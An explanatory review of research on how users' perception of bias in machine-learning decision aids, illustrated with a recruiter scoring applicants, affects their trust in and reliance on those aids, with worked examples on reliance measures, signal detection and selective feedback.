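# Perceived Bias and Human Reliance on Machine-Learning Decision Aids

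## What trust, reliance and bias mean and how they are measured

A machine-learning decision aid is software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new cases or recommend what to do about them, while a person makes the final decision. Employers use such aids to rank job applicants, judges use them to gauge the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and doctors use them to help read scans. In each case, the user must decide whether to follow the aid. Psychologists and engineers studied that choice in cockpits and control rooms long before machine learning became common. Newer research examines how the choice is affected when users believe the aid is biased, or less biased than a person would be.

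Suppose a recruiter has 100 applications to review and an aid that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Partway through, the recruiter begins to suspect that the aid marks down applicants over fifty. The suspicion may be right or wrong, and it may or may not make the recruiter less willing to depend on the scores. Either way, the same people may still get interviews. These are separate facts, and inferring one from another causes a good deal of confusion.

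### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the recruiter's willingness to depend on the aid despite the risk that it is wrong. Reliance is how far the recruiter's final decision follows the aid's recommendation. Researchers on AI advice usually take this distinction between attitude and behaviour from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on automated machinery. Lee and See borrowed from social psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

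Perceived bias is a belief, the first step in that sequence, and it can fail to change either of the later steps. The recruiter may think the scores unfair to older applicants and still be willing to depend on them, perhaps because the alternative is a colleague whose judgement seems worse. Or the recruiter may trust the scores less but use them just as much. Lee and See list workload, lack of time and the user's self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, and a recruiter with 100 applications and one afternoon faces at least the first two.

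Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give a more everyday example. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

Trust can also apply to only part of a system, which Lee and See call specificity. Our recruiter might trust the scores for applicants under fifty and be wary of the rest. A single trust rating from this recruiter would be some average of the two, and would be of little use for learning what happens to the older applicants.

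### What "bias" can mean

Actual bias is systematic error or unequal treatment in the aid's output, whether or not anyone notices it. Perceived bias is the user's belief that the output is biased in this way. Users can perceive bias that is absent or fail to notice bias that is present.

A user may miss a bias that is present. Suppose a hiring aid takes ten points off every applicant over fifty. The recruiter sees applicants one at a time and no single score looks absurd, so the pattern goes unnoticed. A user may also perceive a bias that is absent. Suppose three weak older applicants happen to come up in a row, and the recruiter concludes that the aid is unfair and from then on adds ten points to everyone over fifty. Acting on this mistaken belief introduces unequal treatment into decisions that would otherwise have been free of it.

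Telling the cases apart requires a standard for what the scores should have been. In real hiring, such a standard is hard to find, because the obvious one, later performance ratings from managers, may also be skewed. Experimenters often avoid this problem by building a simulated aid and adding the bias themselves.

"Bias" also refers to different faults in the aid. One is directional error, where the output is wrong in the same direction each time, as when an aid scores every applicant ten points too low. Its effect depends on how the recruiter uses the scores. Inviting the top ten applicants produces the same list as accurate scores would, but inviting everyone above 60 excludes some people who should have passed. In medicine, a model can favour one diagnosis. For *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers gave lay participants advice from a model with either balanced or unbalanced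 classes of disease, and counted how often they chose common cold, influenza or dengue before and after the advice. Those counts would show a shift towards one disease.

Unfair treatment of a group is a different fault. Here the aid takes the ten points off only the applicants over fifty, so the order of the list changes and a recruiter who invites the top ten invites the wrong people. This differs from disparate impact, which means systematically worse outcomes for one group than for another, whatever the cause. An aid can contribute to disparate impact while measuring everyone equally well, if it scores a skill that fewer older applicants have. A recruiter alone can also cause it, even when the scores are even across groups.

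Bias can also mean slant, political or otherwise, which arises mainly with aids that write text. A chatbot might summarise the arguments about a policy in a way that favours one party. Often there is no agreed neutral summary to compare it with, so two users with different politics can disagree about whether the same output is biased and have no test to settle it.

These differences affect what a user could do about the fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If all of an aid's errors were random, judging case by case would be pointless, and the user should always follow whichever is right more often, the aid or their own judgement. A user who knows the pattern in systematic errors can correct for them, as the recruiter can by adding back the ten points. How much the user should then rely on the aid is a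 question for decision theory.

All of these faults belong to the aid. Automation bias, despite its name, belongs to the user.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking the evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the term into use in the 1990s through research on automated cockpits. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid raised no warning. For example, a recruiter makes an omission error by never looking at an applicant's licence because the aid did not flag it. In one cockpit experiment from the 1990s, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut off an engine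 in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Users can be prone to automation bias even when an aid is entirely fair. When the aid is unfair, automation bias is one way its unfair scores can lead to unfair decisions.

Misuse and disuse are broader terms, which Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on a machine. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much disuse. When designers ignore how rare the dangerous event is, most alarms are false, and people learn to disregard them. A few scores that look unfair might similarly teach a recruiter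 to disregard a decision aid, whether or not the scores are unfair.

Algorithm aversion is narrower than disuse because it means rejecting an algorithm's advice where one would accept the same or worse advice from a human. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015 with experiments in which people avoided a statistical forecasting model after seeing it err. For example, a recruiter shows algorithm aversion by dropping an aid after one bad hire while still consulting a colleague with a worse record. The term would not apply if the recruiter ignored all advice.

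In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In hiring, someone showing this pattern would move further towards a score of 50 from "the system" than towards the same score from a colleague. The same person can show either tendency more strongly in some decisions than in others. Some people, for instance, show selective adherence, meaning they follow advice more readily when it matches their own stereotypes or beliefs.

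### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a typical one, in which participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task. The statements include that the system is deceptive, that it is dependable, that it has integrity, and that the respondent is wary of it. Schemmer and colleagues used a shorter scale of four statements, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

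None of these sixteen statements is about whether the system treats different groups of people alike. The last one refers to the interests of the person filling in the form, who in hiring is the recruiter. A recruiter who found the aid dependable but unfair to applicants over fifty could therefore give it a high score without being inconsistent. Measuring perceived bias requires asking about it directly.

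### Measuring reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid's recommendation. It overstates the aid's influence because people often agree with the aid before seeing its recommendation. Suppose a recruiter marks each of 100 applicants as "interview" or "reject", sees the aid's recommendation, and can then revise the decision. The recruiter's first decision matches the recommendation for 60 applicants, and the recruiter keeps all 60 decisions. For the other 40, the recruiter switches to the aid's answer 17 times. The final agreement rate is 77%, but 60 of those 77 agreements existed before the recruiter saw any advice.

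The switching rate deals with this by counting only the cases that began in disagreement. Here it is 17 out of 40, or about 43%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out both fractions and measures appropriate reliance only in cases of initial disagreement, on the ground that the other cases give no clear sign of reliance.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can use weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

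weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a recruiter would have scored an older applicant 70, the aid gives 50, and the recruiter settles on 60, the weight of advice is (60 − 70) / (50 − 70) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the recruiter ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the recruiter adopted it.

Weight of advice doesn't distinguish between discounting an aid and relying fully on its advice after correcting it for bias, which is a serious weakness when the aid is biased. Suppose two recruiters each rate an older applicant at 70, see the aid's score of 50, and settle on 60. One may half-trust the aid and split the difference. The other may believe that the aid takes ten points off older applicants, correct its score to 60, and adopt that figure in full. Both have a weight of advice of 0.5.

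### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

None of the measures described so far accounts for the quality of the advice. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when that improves the decision and overriding it when it does not. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates to measure this. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

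With the recruiter's 40 disagreements, the calculation might go like this:

| First answer | Advice | Recruiter keeps first answer | Recruiter switches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 12 | Relative AI reliance: 12/20 = 60% |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 5 | Relative self-reliance: 15/20 = 75% |

Two rates are more informative than a single switching rate, which would fall both when a recruiter became more suspicious of everything and when a recruiter learned to spot the aid's mistakes. General suspicion would raise the second rate and lower the first, while learning to spot mistakes could raise the second without lowering the first.

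The two rates can still miss group bias when they are calculated for all applicants together. Suppose the aid was wrong and the recruiter right on 20 applicants, 16 of them over fifty. If the recruiter kept their own judgment on 11 of the older applicants and all 4 of the younger ones, self-reliance is 69% for the older group and 100% for the younger. The overall rate of 75% hides this difference, but calculating the rates separately for each group shows it.

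The other problem is harder to fix. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person and the aid begin with the same answer, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the aid. This is sensible in general, but if the recruiter and the aid both undervalue older applicants, they will agree from the start on rejecting many of them, and the calculation will omit all of those rejections. The recruiter could then score well on both rates even if older applicants did badly.

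Other researchers would count those cases as over-reliance, which is one reason results in this field are hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, on which anyone whose final answer matches wrong advice has over-relied, even if they had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes such cases. The remaining two measured whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

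Twenty of the 22 experiments drew on novices, many of them crowd workers, and seven used a simulated aid. Raees and Papangelis also point out that nearly all of these measures require a known right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. For example, neither of the two rates can be calculated for a slanted political summary.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on an aid appropriately. This is partly because a questionnaire records an overall impression, whereas reliance consists of separate decisions about individual cases.

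A 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates the gap between reported trust and reliance. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a real text classifier. Its accuracy was 86%, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction. The highlights raised the rate of switching to correct advice from 30% to 39%, a difference right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). The rate of resisting wrong advice changed little, from 72% to 69%. Average trust on the questionnaire was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in switching.

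Low trust may also lead people to check an aid's advice rather than reject it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on trust scales were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations more, but this link was weak (a correlation of .26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation). Those with lower scores turned to the underlying evidence. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one explained. If the evidence supports the advice, such a person will agree with a system they distrust, and the agreement rate does not show that they checked.

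The kind of trust people lose may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence significantly predicted whether people relied on it. The effect was modest (standardised coefficient .21, p = 0.04), so I would treat this result with caution.

 If it holds up, though, a recruiter who thinks the aid unfair but good at finding productive staff might carry on following it.

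People also follow advisers they rate poorly when they have little other information. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a language model. In one condition, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still came to accept its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time.

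The figure is partly explained by the fact that the last question was the one each student had felt least sure about. In a similar experiment that ended on a question participants had answered correctly and with confidence, they adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer only 21% of the time. Still, each question had only two options, so a student who had concluded that the assistant was always wrong could have picked the option it didn't suggest.

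In another experiment, the students got no feedback. They could tell afterwards that the accurate assistant had made fewer mistakes than the inaccurate one, but they had followed both about equally.

Convenience can also lead people to rely on a source they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. The students used AI constantly even though they thought poorly of its accuracy. One who had called it terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students thought highly of teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

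Pal and colleagues conclude that trust follows from judgements of competence, while reliance follows from access, anonymity and the social discomfort of asking. Eight interviews at one university cannot show how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of how much they relied on AI. The students were also describing where they turn for help, which is broader than adopting a particular answer. But the recruiter, with 100 applications to review in one afternoon, is in a similar position, because the scores may be the only help available, whatever the recruiter thinks of them.

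## How much reliance a biased aid deserves in theory

Relying on scores that seem unfair may be a mistake or a recruiter's best option, depending on how accurate the scores are, how accurate the recruiter would be without them, and whether the recruiter knows where the scores go wrong. Bias matters to all three, but knowing that an aid is biased is not enough to determine how much to rely on it.

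### An aid that works better for one group

Suppose an aid recommends whether to invite or reject each applicant. It is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B, so its error rate is three times as high for group B. The groups are equal in size, and the recruiter working alone is right 75% of the time for both groups.

| Policy | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
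| Ignore the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follow the aid | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Follow it for A only | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

A recruiter who notices the bias and stops using the aid therefore makes more mistakes than one who never notices the bias. Noticing it reduces mistakes only if the recruiter follows the aid for group A and overrides it for group B.

Always following the aid beats ignoring it when group A makes up more than a quarter of the applicants. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group A, always following the aid gives 72% accuracy, and the recruiter would do better alone. Selective use beats both policies in any mix of applicants if the recruiter knows each applicant's group, may lawfully act on it, and has a fair idea of all the accuracy figures.

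One of those figures is the recruiter's own accuracy, which people can easily misjudge. A recruiter who is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 92% will see no reason to use the aid for anyone. Lee and See report that operators with high confidence in themselves and low trust in a machine tend to switch to manual control. In a 1997 study of a simulated navigation aid for drivers, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were surer of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one.

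The recruiter could also do better than 82.5% by deciding in each case whether to follow the aid. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 30% of group A, and the aid is right in three quarters of those disagreements. For group B they disagree on 40%, and the aid is right in about 44% of them. A recruiter who could always tell which side was right would reach 95% overall.

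Nobody accepts all of an aid's good advice and rejects all of its bad advice, but people may manage this in part. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a mathematical study, defines a person's mistake as the gain from reversing the decision they would have made unaided. It assumes that people are more likely to change a decision in response to a recommendation when the original decision was a mistake. Where this holds, even a mediocre aid can help, because users take its good advice more often than its bad advice. The assumption seems less plausible when users share the aid's prejudice, since they may then find its worst recommendations the most convincing.

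### Numerical advice with a known or unknown offset

When the aid gives a score, the recruiter can move part of the way towards it. How far the recruiter should move depends on how much the recruiter's errors and the aid's errors vary. Statisticians measure this with variance, the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Suppose the recruiter's variance is 100 and the aid's is 25, so that their errors typically fall about 10 and 5 points from their respective means. Suppose also that the aid scores everyone too low by a fixed amount that the recruiter knows.

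The fixed amount, or offset, is then harmless, because the recruiter can add it back. After that correction, the recruiter gives the advice a weight *w* and their own estimate a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance of the blend is:

*w*² × 25 + (1 − *w*)² × 100

The blend's variance is smallest when *w* is the recruiter's variance divided by the sum of the recruiter's and the corrected aid's variances, which is 100/125, or 0.8. The blend then has a variance of 20 and a typical error of about 4.5 points, slightly smaller than the corrected aid's and less than half the recruiter's.

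Suppose the recruiter suspects an offset but does not know its size or direction. The aid's scores might be 10 points too high or 10 too low. If the recruiter's beliefs about the offset have a mean of zero and a variance of 100, that variance adds to the aid's ordinary variance of 25, for a total of 125. The aid's weight falls to 100/225, or 0.44, and the typical error rises to about 7.5 points.

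The suspected offset is twice as large as the aid's ordinary errors, yet the advice still deserves nearly half the weight. Ignoring the advice would leave the recruiter with a typical error of 10 points, and keeping the weight at 0.8 would be almost as bad, at 9.2.

These two recruiters can be hard to tell apart, because weight of advice does not distinguish correcting an aid from discounting it. Suppose the first knows that the aid takes ten points off older applicants. If both would rate an older applicant 70 without the aid, and the aid gives 50, the first settles on 62 and the second on 61.

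The two recruiters would reach different final ratings for an applicant whom both initially rate 40. If the aid again gives 50, the first recruiter corrects this to 60 and settles on 56, which is higher than the advice, while the second moves only to 44. To distinguish correction from general discounting, an experimenter therefore needs advice both above and below people's first estimates.

The calculation assumes that the recruiter's estimates are right on average, that both variances are known, that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size, and that the recruiter has no other information about the applicant. It also assumes that the recruiter's errors are independent of the aid's. This last assumption is doubtful in hiring, where an aid may have learned from past ratings by people much like the recruiter.

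Correlation between the recruiter's errors and the aid's can change the best weight considerably. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the corrected advice rises from 0.8 to 1. The recruiter's estimate then repeats so much of the aid's error, and adds so much of its own, that including it does not improve accuracy. Weighting also cannot remove an offset that both parties share. If the recruiter and the aid both score older applicants ten points too low, every weighted average of their scores will also be ten points too low.

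Feedback can reveal an unknown offset. Each time the recruiter learns an applicant's correct score, the difference between it and the aid's score equals the offset plus an ordinary error. Over many cases the ordinary errors average out, leaving the constant offset. If the offset and the ordinary errors both follow bell curves, the variance of the recruiter's uncertainty about the offset after *n* cases is 100/(1 + 4*n*). The weight the aid deserves rises from 0.44 to 0.69 after one case, 0.76 after four and 0.78 after ten.

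The recruiter must separate that feedback by group. If the aid takes ten points off only the older half of the applicants, a recruiter who pools everyone will find that scores are five points too low on average and add five to every score. Older applicants' scores will then still be five points too low, and younger applicants' scores will be five points too high.

Feedback helps much less if the offset changes unpredictably from case to case, because people then can't use past offsets to correct the next score. Trust seems to show a similar pattern. Lee and See cite experiments from 1996 and 2000 with simulated automatic controllers, in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error, which operators could work out how to handle.

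### Alarms, silence and the decision threshold

Many aids show no score and only flag a case or leave it unflagged. The flag usually depends on whether an underlying score passes a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides which errors the user will encounter. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of detection under uncertainty, treats a detector's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from its tendency to raise an alarm.

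Suppose an aid flags applicants whose professional licences may be false. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 have false licences. The table shows the same detector at two thresholds. It distinguishes false licences from genuine ones almost equally well at both.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False licences flagged, out of 50 | 48 | 35 |
| Genuine licences flagged, out of 950 | 190 | 19 |
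| Chance that a flag is right | 20% | 65% |
| Chance that silence is right | 99.7% | 98.4% |

With the low threshold, the aid is prone to false alarms. Four out of five flags are wrong, but the recruiter can be nearly certain about anyone the aid passes. The high threshold makes the aid prone to misses, so 15 false licences get through, but a flag deserves much more attention.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrow sense means taking no precautions when the alarm is silent. A rational user would base compliance on the chance that an alarm is right and reliance on the chance that silence is right.

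Reliance should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. A flag that is right 20% of the time is worth acting on if missing a false licence is more than four times as bad as making a needless check. Such a flag easily justifies a phone call to the licensing body, but it might not justify rejecting the applicant without further evidence.

In practice, users separate the two responses less cleanly than this. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), an experiment with binary alerts, compliance was stable and did not depend on how trustworthy the aid's silence was. But reliance depended partly on how trustworthy the alarms were, which should have been irrelevant. In the licence example, a recruiter tired of false flags might start checking applicants the aid had passed, even though its silence is almost always right. The irrelevant information had no significant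 effect on participants' subjective estimates, so the distortion appeared only in their behaviour.

People can also comply with an uninformative alarm. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a visual signal with help from a simple warning light. The students partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found a useless warning hardest to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging.

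A threshold can cause unfairness even when the detector works equally well for everyone. Suppose the licence aid applies the low threshold to applicants over fifty and the high threshold to the rest. An honest older applicant is then ten times as likely to be flagged as an honest younger one. A recruiter who knows this should be slower to act on a flag for an older applicant, but slightly more willing to accept the absence of one. Trusting the aid less across the board for older applicants would therefore be a mistake.

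The recruiter also cannot fully undo the unequal thresholds, because the flags do not show which older applicants barely passed the threshold. Correcting the aid would require the scores behind the flags.

### Learning when some outcomes stay hidden

People can learn an aid's offset from feedback only if they get feedback, and in many jobs the decision determines whether they do. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it turned away would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

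de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show mathematically how it can stop a user from ever learning whether an aid is any good. Their user resembles a doctor who decides, patient after patient, whether to order a biopsy. The doctor has an impression of each patient and a recommendation from a machine, but does not know whether the machine is better or worse than the doctor's own judgement. The doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of disease seems high enough, and revises the opinion of the machine only after a biopsy, when the truth comes out. They call this habit verification bias.

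A hypothetical example shows why the habit does harm. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 70% and 20%. If a doctor follows the better machine and sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, the doctor biopsies 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones.

Each correct flag multiplies the doctor's odds that this is the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm halves them (0.1/0.2). With equal numbers of each, the odds fall towards zero even when the machine is the better one. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from the 810 healthy patients it correctly did not flag, whom the doctor never counts.

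Once the doctor's opinion of the machine has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to choosing biopsies on personal judgement. The results now include both patients the machine would have flagged and patients it would have cleared. The machine looks good again on this fairer sample, so the doctor resumes following it, and false alarms start to accumulate again. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when cases needing action are rare enough, the user of a better machine wavers like this forever.

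The opposite failure can happen when disease is common. Suppose the doctor has the worse machine and half of the 1,000 patients are sick. A doctor who follows the machine finds disease in 350 of 450 biopsies, which looks like success, but the 150 sick patients the machine missed go home without a biopsy. The doctor may permanently conclude that the worse machine is the better one.

de Véricourt and Gurkan also examine a user who mistrusts the machine and counts its mistakes for more than they are worth. Enough mistrust guarantees that the user will eventually reject a worse machine. It can also guarantee that the user will reject a better one. A mistaken belief that an aid is biased could work in the same way if it made each error look like further proof, and under selective feedback the user might never see the evidence against it.

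These results concern an idealised user, so they do not show how often real doctors make the error. In the model, a user who sees every outcome learns the truth. So does one who reasons correctly about the cases without outcomes, for example from how often the machine's recommendations match the user's own judgement, but this would be hard for a busy doctor.

In hiring, some biases are easier to discover than others because employers only see how the people they hire perform. If an aid favours a group, the employer hires weak applicants from that group and sees them struggle. If it penalises a group, the employer rejects good applicants and never learns that they were good. The employer still has one clue in the performance of those it does hire. If the aid takes 10 points off older applicants' scores, older people hired with a score of 65 should perform about as well as younger people hired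 with 75. But this comparison requires enough older hires, and a large enough penalty will leave none.

An organisation can learn more about whether an aid helps than one recruiter can. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomly choosing the cases in which the decision-maker sees the aid's recommendation. Researchers can then compare decisions made with and without the recommendations to judge whether they help, despite the missing outcomes. The paper also derives rules for when to show a recommendation and when to follow it.

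Without some such effort, distrust can sustain itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which operators who distrust a machine do not use it, so they learn little about it and have no reason to trust it more. A decision aid is less prone to this than an automatic pump controller, because the recruiter can read its recommendation and then ignore it. But reading a recommendation to hire someone does not show the recruiter how well that person would have done the job.

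### Incompetence and unfairness in theories of trust

The calculations so far treat bias as a pattern of errors. A user may instead take it as evidence of what the aid or its developers are like. The 30% error rate on group B could look like incompetence, perhaps because the developers had too few examples from that group, or it could look like unfairness. The main theories of trust imply that these two interpretations should have different effects.

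The distinction comes from research on trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) bases trust on the trusted person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in the relevant area, integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is having motives that align with the truster's.

A recruiter who sees the aid's bias as incompetence rates its ability lower. Because ability is specific to an area, the recruiter should trust the aid less for group B but may go on trusting it for group A. A recruiter who sees the bias as unfairness rates the aid's integrity lower, and doubts about integrity are harder to limit to one set of cases.

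Benevolence may be unaffected, because the bias harms the applicants, while the recruiter decides whether to trust the aid and may be served well by it. The account of Mayer and colleagues therefore predicts that unfairness to others will reduce trust only among users whose principles it violates. A recruiter over fifty might feel more personally affected by the bias.

The three qualities are hard to apply to software because it has no principles or motives. Lee and See replace them with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In their account, the intentions belong to the designers, so a recruiter who suspects unfair intent might lose trust in the vendor and in everything else it sells.

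Lee and See hold that good trust is specific as well as calibrated, where calibrated means that it matches what the machine can do. In the example with two groups, such trust would be high for group A and low for group B, leading to the selective policy that gives 82.5%. A recruiter with a single level of trust for the whole aid can only accept all of its advice, which gives 80%, or reject all of it, which gives 75%.

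Lee and See's account suggests that errors users see as poor performance should lower trust roughly where they occur, and that trust should recover once the aid improves or the user learns the pattern. In experiments from the 1990s with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent ones. These experiments do not show whether people can divide their trust in the same way between two groups of applicants scored by one program. Lee and See also report that trust in a machine tends to depend mostly on its worst behaviour, which would pull overall trust down towards the level deserved by the aid's scores for group B.

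When people attribute an aid's errors to its process or purpose, distrust should spread further, because trust then concerns how the aid works and what it is for more than its record. That distrust should also be harder to repair. Drawing on research in organisations, Lee and See note that demonstrations of reliability may fail when people's concerns are about values, and that imposing rules after a breach of values can make matters worse. Telling a recruiter that the aid is 80% accurate on average would address a concern that it is incompetent, but not a concern that it is unfair.

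They add that trust suffers especially when stated intentions and actions conflict. When people discover that an aid is biased, it should therefore lose more trust if it was sold as a cure for human prejudice than if it was sold as a way to save time.

Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, adapt this framework to machine learning, whose inner workings are often too complex for users to follow. They propose that users trust an aid only if they think well of its performance, and that its process may matter to them only after a mistake or an unintended consequence.

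Alarcon and Capiola give an example of an unintended consequence from the American retailer Target, whose system correctly inferred that a 16-year-old girl was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby supplies. Her father, who had not known, was angry. The objection was to what the company did with the prediction. They expect both errors and unintended consequences to damage trust, but leave open whether the two damage it differently.

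On this account, trust requires apparent competence, which an aid loses when its bias looks like incompetence. An accurate aid that looks unfair still meets this requirement, so the user may keep trusting it while becoming more curious about how it works. The user may also become suspicious. Alarcon and Capiola describe suspicion as a state of uncertainty in which people suspect bad intent, put off judging the system, and think harder about it. Distrust, by contrast, is a settled unwillingness to depend on the system.

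A suspicious recruiter with plenty of time would check more of the scores and might end up following most of them. A recruiter with 100 applications and a single afternoon may not be able to check. Alarcon and Capiola predict that negative feelings combined with little mental effort lead to under-reliance, in which people neglect a useful aid without examining it. The same perceived unfairness could therefore lead to careful use or to neglect, depending on how much time people have. Reliance would also vary with personality and prior beliefs, such as the belief that a machine should be nearly perfect and should be dropped after one error.

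These accounts are theories, and Alarcon and Capiola present theirs as propositions to test. The clearest test would be to tell people about a fault that affects only group B and see whether they still follow the aid's advice about group A. People who see the fault as incompetence should keep following that advice, but the accounts based on integrity and process predict that some who see it as unfairness will stop. That would lower their accuracy on group A by 15 percentage points.

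### When refusing an accurate aid is reasonable

Calling that loss of accuracy a mistake assumes that every error counts the same, whoever suffers it, and users need not accept that assumption. Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's own goals. If one of those goals is to treat applicants fairly, an accurate but unfair aid does not fully serve it, so low trust in the aid can be well calibrated.

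Suppose the recruiter's employer requires the same policy for both groups, so the recruiter must either always follow the aid or always ignore it. Following it raises overall accuracy from 75% to 80%. Accuracy rises by 15 points on group A but falls by 5 on group B. A recruiter who thinks an error against group B is more than three times as bad as one against group A should refuse the aid. A recruiter whose priority is protecting the group that fares worst should also refuse it, because that group's accuracy is 75% without the aid and 70% with it.

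A weight of three might be defensible if members of group B have few other employers to turn to, or if they have already lost many jobs to the same kind of error. Without such a reason, refusing the aid makes decisions worse for many people in order to spare a smaller number.

The case for refusal weakens if the recruiter may follow the aid for group A only. Group B then gets the same 75% accuracy as it would without the aid, so refusing the aid would lower accuracy for group A without raising it for group B. Someone could still object to the 15-point gap itself. Ignoring the aid is better if each point of gap is as bad as losing more than half a point of overall accuracy. Philosophers call closing a gap this way levelling down, and many reject it because it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

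Competition for places complicates that reply. If there are only ten interviews, more accurate decisions about group A could change who gets them, and group B might get fewer even though its members are assessed as accurately as before. Selective use also means applying different procedures to different groups, which an employer or a court may forbid even if it improves accuracy.

All of these arguments assume a recruiter who is equally accurate on both groups. Suppose instead that the recruiter, working alone, is right 80% of the time on group A and 60% on group B. The aid, at 90% and 70%, has the same 20-point gap but is more accurate on both groups. A recruiter who rejected it because of its bias would make more errors on both groups and leave the gap unchanged.

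## Studies of whether people see machines as less biased than humans

Whether a recruiter would reject a decision aid depends partly on how biased the recruiter thinks people are. To study whether people see machines as less biased than humans, psychologists have mostly used vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented decision. Some participants read that a person made the decision and others that an algorithm did, and everyone rates the decider for bias, fairness or trustworthiness. If the descriptions are otherwise identical, any difference in average ratings comes from whether participants think a person or an algorithm made the decision.

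Vignettes can measure perceived bias directly, which the usual trust questionnaires do not. They seldom measure reliance, because participants judge decision-makers they will never work with, and in most vignettes the machine decides alone. People are also poor judges of how much an algorithm affects them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a biased algorithm made participants more biased by as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

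### The expectation that machines are neutral

Across seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, found that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, because they see algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) also found that people expect algorithms to treat everyone equally, because they believe algorithms apply their rules regardless of whom they are judging. Members of stigmatised groups shared this expectation.

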